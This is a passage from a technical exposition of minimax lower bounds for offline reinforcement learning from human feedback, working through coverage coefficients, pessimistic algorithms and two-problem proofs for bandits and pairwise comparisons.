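# Minimax lower bounds on offline RLHF: why learning from preference data cannot reliably match poorly covered policies

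## What does it mean to compete with a policy that the data barely cover?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another decision-making system, on people's judgements of its outputs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) describe the usual sequence for language models in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Developers pre-train a model, collect several answers to each of many prompts, and have people rank the answers. They use the rankings to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. They then fine-tune the language model to produce answers that score highly.

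RLHF is offline when all the human judgements are collected before learning starts and none are added later. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute this practice to the cost and delay of gathering human feedback in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They say its main drawback is that the answers in the dataset come from an earlier model, so training on them can reinforce that model's bad habits, and an excellent answer that the model almost never wrote will hardly appear in the data.

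An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm loses no more than a certain amount of reward. A minimax lower bound shows that every algorithm loses at least a certain amount on some problem in a stated class. Both bounds depend on how well the dataset covers the policy that the learner is trying to match, and we can define all the quantities in them with a single prompt.

### One prompt and four possible responses

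Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. An existing model produces response 1 with probability 89.9%, response 2 with probability 10%, response 3 with probability 0.1%, and never produces response 4. These probabilities form the data distribution $\mu$, from which the responses in the fixed dataset are drawn. This kind of problem is called a multi-armed bandit, and each response is an arm.

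A policy assigns a probability to each response, and the existing model is a policy. Each response $a$ has a true reward $r(a)$, here between 0 and 1, which measures how good the response is. The learner never sees this reward. The value of a policy is its average true reward, $J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$.

To judge a learned policy $\hat\pi$ one needs something to hold it against. This is the comparator, $\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}$, and the suboptimality of the learned policy is the difference

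$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi).$$

The comparator is often the optimal policy, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lets it be any policy one may wish to compete with. When the learned policy beats its comparator, the suboptimality is negative.

The coverage coefficient measures how badly the data distribution underrepresents what the comparator does:

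$$C=\max_a \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

Much of the literature calls this quantity a concentrability coefficient. For a comparator that always gives one response, it equals one divided by that response's share of the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) state it this way for bandits in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. If response 2 is the best, its share is 1 in 10 and $C=10$. If response 3 is the best, its share is 1 in 1,000 and $C=1{,}000$. If response 4 is the best, its share is zero, and Jiang and Xie, like most authors, count the ratio as infinite.

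A comparator can also mix responses. One that gives response 3 in 1% of cases and response 1 otherwise has a coefficient of 10 (0.01 divided by 0.001), the same as a comparator that always gives response 2. So a policy can use a rare response and still be decently covered, provided it does so sparingly. The comparator that matches the data distribution exactly has the smallest possible coefficient, $C=1$.

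Single-policy coverage is the condition that $C$ is finite for one comparator. All-policy coverage requires a finite $C$ for every policy, and the example fails it because of response 4, even if response 4 is worthless and response 1 is the best. Even when all-policy coverage holds, the largest coefficient can be enormous. With $K$ possible responses, some response has a share of at most $1/K$, so the largest coefficient is at least $K$ however the data are designed, and the number of possible answers to a real prompt is astronomical. According to the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early analyses of offline learning nonetheless required all-policy coverage, a condition that is often too restrictive in practice. Rashidinejad and colleagues were among those who moved the theory to single-policy coverage, with the best policy as the comparator.

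### What the dataset contains and what "offline" forbids

In RLHF the learner does not receive scores. It receives the outcomes of comparisons, and the standard assumption about them is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $a_1$ to response $a_2$ is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2)=\sigma\big(r(a_1)-r(a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of its comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Only the difference in reward enters the formula, so adding the same number to every reward does not change the win probabilities. It also does not change which response is best, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

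Responses that are rare in the data are also rare in comparisons. If both responses in a pair come independently from the data distribution above, response 3 appears in about 0.2% of pairs, or roughly 20 of 10,000 comparisons, and response 4 never appears.

An offline learner cannot collect new preference data to fill this gap. It cannot ask a person to compare response 3 with response 1 again, choose which pairs people judge, or try out a policy and see how people react. It can compute as long as it likes on the data it has, and it can even generate new responses and score them with a reward model, as developers do in the fine-tuning step. But the reward model is trained on the old labels, so its scores add no new information about what people prefer.

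The cleanest results are for a simpler dataset, so we begin there. Each of its $N$ data points is one response with a noisy score. Zhu and colleagues extend the same ideas to comparisons, where a related quantity, feature coverage $\Lambda$, replaces $\sqrt{C}$.

### Pessimism

The greedy rule estimates the reward of each response from the data and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Rashidinejad and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the best response always scores 1/2 and makes up most of the data, while every other response scores either 0 or 1 and averages 1/4. If ten of these inferior responses appear in the data exactly once each, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of them scored 1, in which case the greedy rule prefers it to the best response. They prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 and any loss below 0.3, there is a bandit in which the best response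 makes up over 90% of the data and the greedy rule still loses that much on average. More data do not help, because the bandit can change with the size of the dataset.

Pessimism fixes this by choosing the policy whose worst-case value, over all rewards consistent with the data, is highest. In a bandit, this comes down to computing a lower confidence bound $L(a)$ for each response and picking the response $\hat a$ with the highest $L$. The bound is the estimated reward minus a penalty of order one over the square root of the number of times the response appears in the data, set so that $L(a)$ lies below the true reward with high probability. A response seen once with a perfect score now carries a large penalty, so it is no longer chosen because of a lucky score.

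The argument for why this works, which Jiang and Xie give, takes a line or two. Let $a$ be any response one would like to match. The true reward of the chosen response is at least $L(\hat a)$, because $L$ is a lower bound, and $L(\hat a)$ is at least $L(a)$, because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound of all. Hence

$$r(a)-r(\hat a)\ \le\ r(a)-L(a).$$

The right-hand side involves only $a$, so the bound does not depend on uncertainty about the other responses, however poorly the data cover them. The comparator response appears about $N/C$ times, so its uncertainty is of order $\sqrt{C/N}$. Pessimism therefore loses at most about $\sqrt{C/N}$ against any comparator, where $C$ is that comparator's own coefficient.

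With 10,000 data points, the expression gives roughly 0.03 for a response that the data distribution produces 1 time in 10, and roughly 0.32 for one that it produces 1 time in 1,000. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues also has a logarithmic factor, which more than triples the first number in the four-response example. The theorem also requires $N$ to be at least $8C\log N$, which means over 90,000 data points for $C=1{,}000$. It guarantees nothing for a response that never appears. More generally, Steier (2025) states in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible with an infinite coefficient unless one makes further assumptions about the problem.

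A learner can still do well when the best response is rare in the data, because the guarantee holds for all comparators simultaneously and we can use the one that gives the tightest bound. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives such a bound for bandits whose sample counts are known. It bounds the pessimistic rule's loss relative to the best response by the minimum, over all responses, of the sum of two terms. The first is how much worse that response is than the best one, and the second is a margin that grows as the response becomes rarer in the data.

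This example uses invented rewards to illustrate the trade-off. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, response 4 is left out, and each response appears exactly as often as its share predicts. The table shows the bound of Xiao and colleagues at a confidence setting of 1%. The smallest entry in each row is the guarantee.

| Data points | Via response 1 | Via response 2 | Via response 3 |
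|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.42 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

With little data, the best available guarantee is to do nearly as well as response 1, which is common in the data. Competing with response 3 directly gives the best guarantee only once there are a million data points, and even then it is only slightly better than the guarantee for response 2. Competing with a policy that the data barely cover is therefore possible in principle, but until the dataset is very large, a better-covered policy gives a stronger guarantee.

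Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the loss into parts. One part, spurious correlation, arises when a poorly sampled and irrelevant option looks good by chance, as in the greedy example above. Another, intrinsic uncertainty, arises because the data may contain too little about the best policy itself. They prove that pessimism removes the spurious correlation. They also prove a lower bound showing that, for a class of sequential problems with linear structure, no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty.

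### How to read a minimax lower bound

An upper bound for pessimism leaves open whether some cleverer algorithm could do better. Rashidinejad and colleagues answer with a statement about all algorithms. Let $\mathcal M(C)$ be the class of bandit problems in which the best response has a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. An instance in this class consists of a data distribution $\mu$ together with a reward distribution $R$ for each response. For $C\ge 2$ they prove that

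$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\ \sup_{(\mu,R)\in\mathcal M(C)}\ \mathbb E\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\ \ge\ c\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\sqrt{C/N}\Big),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $c$ is a constant that depends on neither $C$ nor $N$. The expectation averages over the luck of the draw in the dataset.

An algorithm here is any rule that turns a dataset into a policy. On the left-hand side, the supremum (sup) is the largest average loss a given algorithm suffers on any instance in the class, and the infimum (inf) is the smallest such loss over all algorithms. The inequality therefore means that every algorithm loses an amount of order $\sqrt{C/N}$ on at least one instance in the class. Pessimism achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can improve on pessimism's worst case by much.

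A minimax lower bound takes the worst case over instances separately for each algorithm, so the bad instance may depend on the algorithm. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always answers with response 3 loses nothing on instances where response 3 is best. This is compatible with the bound because the same rule does very badly on other instances in the class.

This makes it possible to keep apart some claims that readers of the literature often run together:

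- *A given algorithm fails.* This is a claim about one procedure, and a better procedure can cure the failure. The greedy rule above is an example. Zhu and colleagues prove a counterpart for comparisons: they construct a problem with four responses on which the usual approach, fitting rewards by maximum likelihood and then choosing the top-scoring response, loses at least 0.1 on average for every dataset larger than one comparison. On the same problem, the pessimistic version has a loss that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.
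- *Every algorithm fails on some instance.* This is the content of a minimax lower bound. No change of algorithm cures it; only more data, better data or further assumptions about the problem do.
- *Every algorithm fails on this instance.* In the setting described here this is always false. For any single instance there is a constant rule, the one that always gives the best response, whose loss is zero. What the learner lacks is a way of knowing which constant rule to use.

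A lower bound therefore shows that no guarantee better than $\sqrt{C/N}$ follows from assuming coverage at level $C$ alone. It does not show that any real prompt is hard, given people's real preferences. If we know more about the instance, the class of possible instances shrinks and the bound may no longer apply.

Whether pessimism has a better worst case than other rules depends on the class of instances. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of times each response appears and let the rewards vary freely. In that class the pessimistic rule, the greedy rule and even an optimistic rule, which adds a bonus to rarely seen responses, all attain the best possible worst case up to logarithmic factors. This is because the class always includes instances where the least sampled response is the best one, and no rule can do well on those. The worst case is then of order one over the square root of the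 smallest count for all three rules. The class $\mathcal M(C)$ excludes instances where the best response is rarer than $1/C$. On the remaining instances, the greedy rule can still do badly by choosing a rarely seen response whose estimated reward is high by chance, so pessimism has the better worst case.

Xiao and colleagues also show that no algorithm is close to the best on every instance, because any algorithm that is optimal in one environment suffers arbitrarily larger loss than necessary in another. Pessimism does well when the data contain many samples of at least one good response. Optimism does well when the data contain many samples of every bad response, so any response left over must be good. Their simulations with 100 arms show both patterns. They do give a reason to lean towards pessimism. If the heavily sampled responses are chosen at random from 100, the pessimistic rule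 has the smaller loss bound with probability at least 99%, though with only two responses the guarantee falls to one half. This result compares upper bounds on the loss, not the loss itself, and a language model does not choose its responses at random in this way. A model that already gives mostly decent answers probably produces data that favour pessimism, but this is a judgement about the data and does not follow from the minimax bound.

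## Why can no algorithm beat the coverage limit in a simple bandit?

Most proofs that offline learning must fail somewhere compare two problems that produce the same or nearly the same data but have different best responses. A learner can use only the data, so it behaves about the same way on both problems and does badly on at least one.

### When the data never contain the best response

Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023) give the simplest case in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. A prompt has three possible responses, each with a fixed reward. Responses 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 0 and 1 in problem A, and 0, 1 and 0 in problem B. The dataset contains only response 1, which earns 0 in both problems.

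Both problems produce exactly this dataset, however large it is, so the learner must use the same policy on both. Suppose the policy gives the three responses with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. It loses $1-p_3$ on problem A and $1-p_2$ on problem B. The two losses add up to $2-p_2-p_3=1+p_1$, which is at least 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. This bound does not depend on chance in the data, because the learner can receive only one dataset.

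Tossing a coin between responses 2 and 3 achieves an expected loss of exactly 1/2. The pessimistic rule does worse because it gives unseen responses the largest penalty. Once response 1 has appeared often enough to have a smaller penalty, the rule picks it and loses 1 on both problems.

The lower bound on worst-case loss rises with the number of unseen responses. Suppose there are $K$ of them, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. This gives $K$ possible problems, each with a different response worth 1. Any policy's losses on these problems add up to at least $K-1$, so it loses at least $1-1/K$ on one of them. With 100 unseen responses, that is 0.99.

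The loss can still be small when the coverage coefficient is infinite. Suppose the comparator gives an unseen response in only 1% of cases and otherwise gives well-covered ones. Its coefficient is infinite, but the unseen response contributes at most 0.01 to its value, so a learner that matches the rest of its behaviour loses at most 0.01 because of the missing data. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove a general version for sequential problems. Beyond its ordinary statistical error, their algorithm loses essentially no more than the total probability with which the optimal policy takes steps that never appear in the data.

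### Two problems that a learner can barely tell apart

Now suppose the data contains the best response, but only rarely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the $\sqrt{C/N}$ lower bound for this case with just two responses, each scoring 0 or 1. The derivation here follows their construction, with tighter constants.

The data distribution gives the rare response with probability $1/C$ and the common response otherwise, where $C\ge 2$. The common response scores 1 with probability $1/2$. The rare response scores 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$ in the "plus" problem and $1/2-\delta$ in the "minus" problem, so which response is better depends on the problem.

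Let $A$ be the event that the learner picks the rare response. The learner loses $\delta$ on the plus problem whenever $A$ does not happen, and it loses $\delta$ on the minus problem whenever $A$ does happen. If $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the average losses, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities over datasets of $N$ points, then

$$L_++L_-=\delta\,\big[P_+(\text{not }A)+P_-(A)\big].$$

The bracket is the sum of two error probabilities. The learner can make it small only if datasets from the two problems look different.

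The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different they look. It is the average logarithm of how much likelier a dataset is under the problem that produced it than under the other problem. Both problems produce the rare response equally often, and the common response scores in the same way in both, so only data points that contain the rare response contribute to the divergence. Each of these contributes $2\delta\ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$, which is about $8\delta^2$. They make up a share $1/C$ of the data, and the contributions of independent points add up, so the divergence between the two datasets is

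$$D=\frac{N}{C}\cdot 2\delta\ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\ \approx\ \frac{8\delta^2N}{C}.$$

For $\delta$ up to 1/4 the exact value exceeds the approximation by less than 10%.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this divergence into a limit on the two errors. For every event $A$,

$$P_+(\text{not }A)+P_-(A)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 e^{-D}.$$

The left-hand side is at least the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all datasets of the smaller of the two probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, twice the overlap is at least the square of $\sum\sqrt{P_+P_-}$. By Jensen's inequality, that square is at least $e^{-D}$.

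Since the larger of two losses is at least half their sum, every learner satisfies

$$\max(L_+,L_-)\ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{4}\,e^{-D}.$$

The last step is to choose $\delta$, which should be large enough that a mistake causes a large loss but small enough that the two problems are hard to tell apart. Setting $\delta=\sqrt{C/(8N)}$ makes $D$ about 1. When $N\ge 2C$, this $\delta$ is at most 1/4 and $D$ is at most $\ln 3$, so the loss is at least $\delta/12$, or about $0.029\sqrt{C/N}$. When $N<2C$, setting $\delta=1/4$ gives a loss of at least 1/48. In both cases, every learner has a loss of at least $\frac{1}{48}\min(1,\sqrt{C/N})$ on one of the two problems.

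Rashidinejad and colleagues use looser steps. They bound the divergence by $200N\delta^2/C$ and set $\delta$ to $\sqrt{C/N}$, which leaves a constant of $e^{-200}/4$. This does not affect their theorem, which concerns only the rate, but a constant that small makes the bound uninformative about actual datasets.

The table applies the derivation to 10,000 data points. The best possible rule for this pair of problems picks the rare response if its average score is above 1/2, and the last column gives that rule's loss. By a normal approximation, the rule errs about 24% of the time on either problem.

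| $C$ | Appearances of the rare response | $\delta$ | Floor from the derivation | Loss of the best rule for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.0010 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | about 100 | 0.035 | 0.0032 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

Each tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the loss by about 3.2, the square root of 10. The derivation understates the true loss by a factor of less than 3.

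The gap to the known upper bounds is much wider. For two responses and this much data, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism loses at most 0.15 when $C=10$ and 0.49 when $C=100$, with probability at least 98%. These bounds are more than fifty times the losses in the last column. For $C=1{,}000$ their theorem needs more than 36,000 data points, so it guarantees nothing here. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the loss grows with $C$ and shrinks with $N$, but they do not determine its size for a given dataset.

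The floor depends on $N$ and $C$ only through $N/C$, the expected number of times the rare response appears. Adding examples of the common response therefore does not lower the floor, even if they make the dataset ten times larger.

The hard pair also changes with $N$, because $\delta$ shrinks as the data grow. On a fixed problem, the loss falls much faster. If $C=100$ and the rare response is better or worse by 0.1, the rule that compares averages picks the wrong response about 2% of the time with 10,000 data points and almost never with 100,000. The lower bound of order $\sqrt{C/N}$ therefore applies to a class that includes problems with arbitrarily small differences in reward. If the class excludes small differences, faster rates are possible, as Nguyen-Tang and colleagues show for sequential problems with linear structure.

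### When the best response makes up most of the data

The derivation needs $C\ge 2$ because both problems must belong to the class $\mathcal M(C)$, in which the best response has a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. In the plus problem, the best response has a share of $1/C$, so its coefficient is exactly $C$. In the minus problem, the other response is best, and its coefficient is $C/(C-1)$, which is at most $C$ only if $C\ge2$. With $C=1.5$, for example, the best response in the minus problem makes up a third of the data, so its coefficient is 3 and the problem is outside the class.

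If $C$ is below 2, the best response makes up more than half of the data on average. A learner that knows this can ignore the scores and pick the response that appears most often. It fails only if the best response happens to appear in half of the data or less. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss of this rule by an expression that simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{4(C-1)}{C^2}\right)^{N/2}.$$

With 100 data points and $C=1.5$, the bound is about 0.003. With 1,000 data points, it is about $10^{-26}$. The bound weakens as $C$ approaches 2 because the majority shrinks. For $C=1.9$, it is still 0.25 with 1,000 data points and falls to about one in a million with 10,000.

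To prove a lower bound for this range, Rashidinejad and colleagues have to change the data distribution as well as the rewards. In one problem the first response is the best and makes up a share $1/C$ of the data, and in the other the second response is the best and has that share. A learner can now tell the problems apart by counting how often each response appears, so the divergence grows quickly with $N$ even if the scores reveal little. The resulting lower bound on the loss shrinks exponentially with $N$, as the upper bound does. At $C=1.5$ the lower bound is of order $2^{-N}$ and the upper bound is about $0.94^N$, which leaves a wide range for the exponent.

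This fast rate comes from how often each response appears in the data rather than from the scores. If whoever produced the data picks the best response most of the time, it is enough to copy the most frequent response, a simple form of imitation learning. In the hard pair for $C\ge 2$, both problems have the same data distribution, so the frequencies don't show which response is better. Copying the most frequent response fails there even with unlimited data, because the best response can be a minority choice. A language model rarely gives one particular long answer more than half of the time, so the case $C<2$ probably matters mainly for short answers or for data from experts who nearly always agree.

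### Many prompts

Real datasets contain many prompts. In a contextual bandit the learner sees a context, here a prompt $s$, and then chooses a response. Prompts arrive with probabilities $\rho(s)$, the data distribution $\mu(s,a)$ covers pairs of a prompt and a response, and the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ becomes

$$C=\max_s\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^\star(s))}.$$

For $S\ge2$ prompts and any $C\ge1$, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that every learner has an average loss, on some problem in the class, of at least a constant times

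$$\min\!\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}\right).$$

For large $C$, the first term is the two-response lower bound with the data split among the $S$ prompts. Each prompt gets about $N/S$ data points, so $\sqrt{C/N}$ becomes $\sqrt{SC/N}$. With 10,000 data points and $C=10$, the bound is about 0.03 for a single prompt, and the first term is about 0.3 for 100 equally likely prompts. The learner would need about 100 times as much data to match its accuracy on one prompt.

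A formal proof must rule out the learner doing well on most prompts by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues give each prompt one common response and one rare response, with a sign for each prompt that determines whether the rare response is better or worse by $\delta$. They then select at least $e^{S/8}$ sign patterns, any two of which differ on at least a quarter of the prompts. No policy can do well on two such patterns, since its losses on them add up to at least $\delta/4$. Fano's inequality extends the two-problem argument to many patterns. If the divergence between the datasets is small compared with the logarithm of the number of patterns, every learner often picks the wrong one. The divergence is at most $16\delta^2N/C$ and the logarithm is at least $S/8$, so the learner cannot reliably tell the patterns apart even when $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{SC/N}$.

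For $C$ between 1 and 2, the factor $C-1$ appears because only some prompts can be hard. The construction puts a total probability of $C-1$ on hard prompts, which have two equally common responses, and the remaining probability on a prompt with only one response. The loss on the hard prompts is of order $\sqrt{S/((C-1)N)}$, and multiplying it by their total probability gives $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N}$.

The second term, $S/N$, remains even when $C=1$ and the data come entirely from the optimal policy, because some prompts may be too rare to appear in the dataset. A prompt with probability $1/N$ is missing from a dataset of $N$ points about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess the response. The chance of never seeing the best response shrinks exponentially in $N$ when there is only one prompt, but with several prompts, some can have probability about $1/N$, so the loss from guessing shrinks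 only like $1/N$.

When $C=1.5$, picking the most frequent response for each prompt is no longer a good rule either, because the best response can be in the minority on prompts that make up almost half of the total. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any $C$ between 1 and 2, there is a problem on which this rule loses at least $C-1$ in the limit of infinite data, or at least 0.5 when $C=1.5$. They also prove a similar lower bound for sequential decisions, with extra factors for the length of the sequence.

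If no prompt appears twice in a dataset, $S$ is at least $N$, and the lower bound is a constant regardless of $C$. A learner that treats every prompt as a separate problem then has no useful guarantee, even with data from the optimal policy. To get one, it must assume some relationship between the rewards on different prompts.

### Measuring the loss against the comparator's own uncertainty

Jin and colleagues study one such assumption, the linear Markov decision process, a sequential problem in which the rewards and the chances of moving between situations are linear functions of known features. Data on one prompt then helps with other prompts that have similar features. They make no assumption about coverage and require only that the recorded rewards and next situations come from the real problem. Whoever collected the data could have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially.

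Without a coefficient to define the class of problems, the floor needs another yardstick. Jin and colleagues use the uncertainty of the dataset about the optimal policy itself. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the feature vector of an action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\Lambda_h$ be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data at step $h$, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it can be inverted. The uncertainty of the optimal policy over $H$ steps is

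$$U(\pi^\star)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\right].$$

In a bandit with one prompt and a separate feature for each response, the coverage limit is approximately $1/\sqrt{n(a^\star)}$, where $n(a^\star)$ is the number of times the best response appears in the data.

The lower bound has the form of a ratio. For every algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset such that

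$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)}{U(\pi^\star)}\right]\ \ge\ c$$

for a positive constant $c$. In the other direction, the pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues has a loss of at most $U(\pi^\star)$ times a factor of order $dH$ and a logarithm, where $d$ is the number of features. The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps.

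The two-response example shows where the constant comes from. If the rare response appears a fixed $n$ times, at most half of the data, and $\delta=1/\sqrt{8n}$, then the loss on one of the two problems is at least about $0.03/\sqrt n$. On the plus problem, the best response is the rare one, with uncertainty $1/\sqrt n$. On the minus problem, the best response is the common one, with uncertainty at most $1/\sqrt n$. Whichever problem has the larger loss, the ratio of that loss to the best response's uncertainty is therefore at least about 0.03 for any $n$, without any assumption about $C$.

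A decomposition of the loss helps to explain why this particular uncertainty is the right yardstick. Write $\hat r$ for the values the learner assigns to responses and $\hat a$ for the response it picks. Then

$$r(a^\star)-r(\hat a)=\big[r(a^\star)-\hat r(a^\star)\big]+\big[\hat r(\hat a)-r(\hat a)\big]+\big[\hat r(a^\star)-\hat r(\hat a)\big].$$

The first two brackets are the intrinsic uncertainty and the spurious correlation described earlier. The third is the optimisation error, which is zero or negative if the learner picks the response with the highest assigned value. With high probability, a pessimistic learner assigns values below the true rewards, so the second bracket is also zero or negative, and only the error on the best response remains.

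### Do the bounds favour pessimism?

A pessimistic rule can lose more than a simple comparison of averages on the hard pair of problems. In the table's last row, the rare response appears about 10 times. If the rule's confidence parameter is 1%, its penalty on the rare response is about 0.55, so it never picks that response, even if the response scores 1 every time. On the plus problem, the rule therefore loses all of $\delta$, or 0.11, while comparing averages loses about 0.027. Pessimism also does worse in the example with no coverage, where a coin toss between the unseen responses has half the worst-case loss of pessimism.

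A short calculation shows why greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules all come out minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when Xiao and colleagues fix the number of appearances of each response. Consider rules that pick the response with the highest value of $\hat r(a)+\alpha/\sqrt{n(a)}$, where $\hat r(a)$ is now the average score. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic one. Suppose every average score is within $\beta/\sqrt{n(a)}$ of the true reward, and $\alpha$ lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Then

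$$r(a^\star)-r(\hat a)\ \le\ \frac{\beta+\alpha}{\sqrt{n(\hat a)}}+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a^\star)}}.$$

The upper bound depends only on the count of the best response when $\alpha=-\beta$, and only on the count of the chosen response when $\alpha=\beta$. The greedy rule's bound is the average of these two. In all three cases the upper bound is at most $2\beta$ over the square root of the smallest count, and the two-problem argument gives a lower bound of the same order.

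Pessimism has an advantage in $\mathcal M(C)$ because the term with $n(a^\star)$ is controlled there but the term with $n(\hat a)$ is not, since a bad response can still be rare. An example with two responses shows the difference. The best response always scores 1/2, while the other is sampled with probability $1/N$ and scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The bad response appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and in a quarter of those it scores 1, so the greedy rule picks it and loses 1/4. These datasets alone give the greedy rule an average loss of about 0.02 for every $N$, while pessimism rejects a response with only a single good score.

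The ratio of Jin and colleagues separates the rules in the same way. In this example the uncertainty of the best response is about $1/\sqrt N$, so the greedy rule's ratio is at least $0.02\sqrt N$, while the ratio of pessimism stays below a logarithmic factor. Xiao and colleagues also propose a weighted minimax criterion, which measures the loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best response, and they use it to justify pessimism. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of criterion. Dividing by the uncertainty of the best response gives little weight to large losses when that response is rare and more weight to small losses when it is common, which is the same trade that pessimism makes. Someone who cares about the loss itself, and suspects that excellent responses are rare in the data, has no reason to accept this criterion.

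Pessimism can also fall short within $\mathcal M(C)$, when a single prompt has a coefficient below 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider the rule with a penalty of $\sqrt{L/n(a)}$, where $L$ sets the degree of caution. As $L$ goes to zero the rule becomes greedy, and as $L$ grows it turns into the most-frequent rule. They prove two lower bounds on its loss:

- At $C=1.5$, there is a problem on which the loss is at least of order $\min(\sqrt L/N,\,1/\sqrt N)\cdot e^{-32L}$. The worse response sometimes scores well enough by luck to overcome its penalty.
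- At $C=6$, there is a problem on which the loss is at least of order $\min(1,\sqrt{L/N})$. The penalty on the best response, which makes up a sixth of the data, pushes the rule towards the more common one.

An exponentially small loss at $C=1.5$ requires $L$ to grow like a power of $N$, but then the loss at $C=6$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. With the usual choice, where $L$ grows like $\log N$, the rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best rate at $C=6$, but its loss at $C=1.5$ falls no faster than polynomially in $N$. A learner that does not know whether $C$ is below 2 therefore cannot choose an $L$ that makes the rule optimal across the whole range.

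The conflict disappears when there are two or more prompts, because some prompts may be missing from the data and no algorithm can then achieve the exponential rate. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule, with $L$ of order $\log N$ for a fixed number of prompts and responses, matches the contextual floor up to logarithmic factors for every $C\ge1$, without using the value of $C$.

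## Does the limit hold when the data are comparisons instead of scores?

The limit also holds for comparisons, and the loss still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. Coverage means something different, however, because a comparison measures only the difference in reward between two responses, while a score measures the reward of one. The data must therefore cover the differences between the comparator's response and the alternatives. A dataset can contain every response many times and still not cover these differences.

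Suppose half of a dataset compares response 1 with response 2, and the other half compares response 3 with response 4. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, so $C=4$ whichever one is best. In problem A the four rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. In problem B they are 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. The differences within each pair are the same in both problems, so under the Bradley–Terry model any given dataset is equally likely in either problem. A learner loses at least 0.3 on problem A when it picks response 3 or 4, and at least 0.3 on problem B when it picks response 1 or 2. Its average losses on the two problems therefore add up to at least 0.3, so it loses at least 0.15 on average on one of them, even with unlimited data. If the data were scores for the same responses, the loss would shrink to zero as the dataset grew.

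This failure cannot occur when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, because any two responses that $\mu$ produces will eventually be compared. It can occur when someone chooses which responses to pair, for instance by comparing each model's answers only with other answers from the same model.

### How much information one comparison carries

The two-problem argument for scores carries over to comparisons. With the same plus and minus problems, the rare response now beats the common one with probability $\sigma(\delta)$ in the first and $\sigma(-\delta)$ in the second. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is exactly $\delta$, so one comparison adds to the KL divergence

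$$\big[\sigma(\delta)-\sigma(-\delta)\big]\,\delta=\delta\tanh(\delta/2)\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

A single 0-or-1 score of the rare response contributed about $8\delta^2$ to the divergence, 16 times as much as a comparison does. This is because a reward gap of $\delta$ moves the probability of winning a comparison by only about $\delta/4$, and the divergence depends on the square of that shift. The factor of 16 depends on the unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues note that practitioners may divide the rewards by a temperature, which changes the unit.

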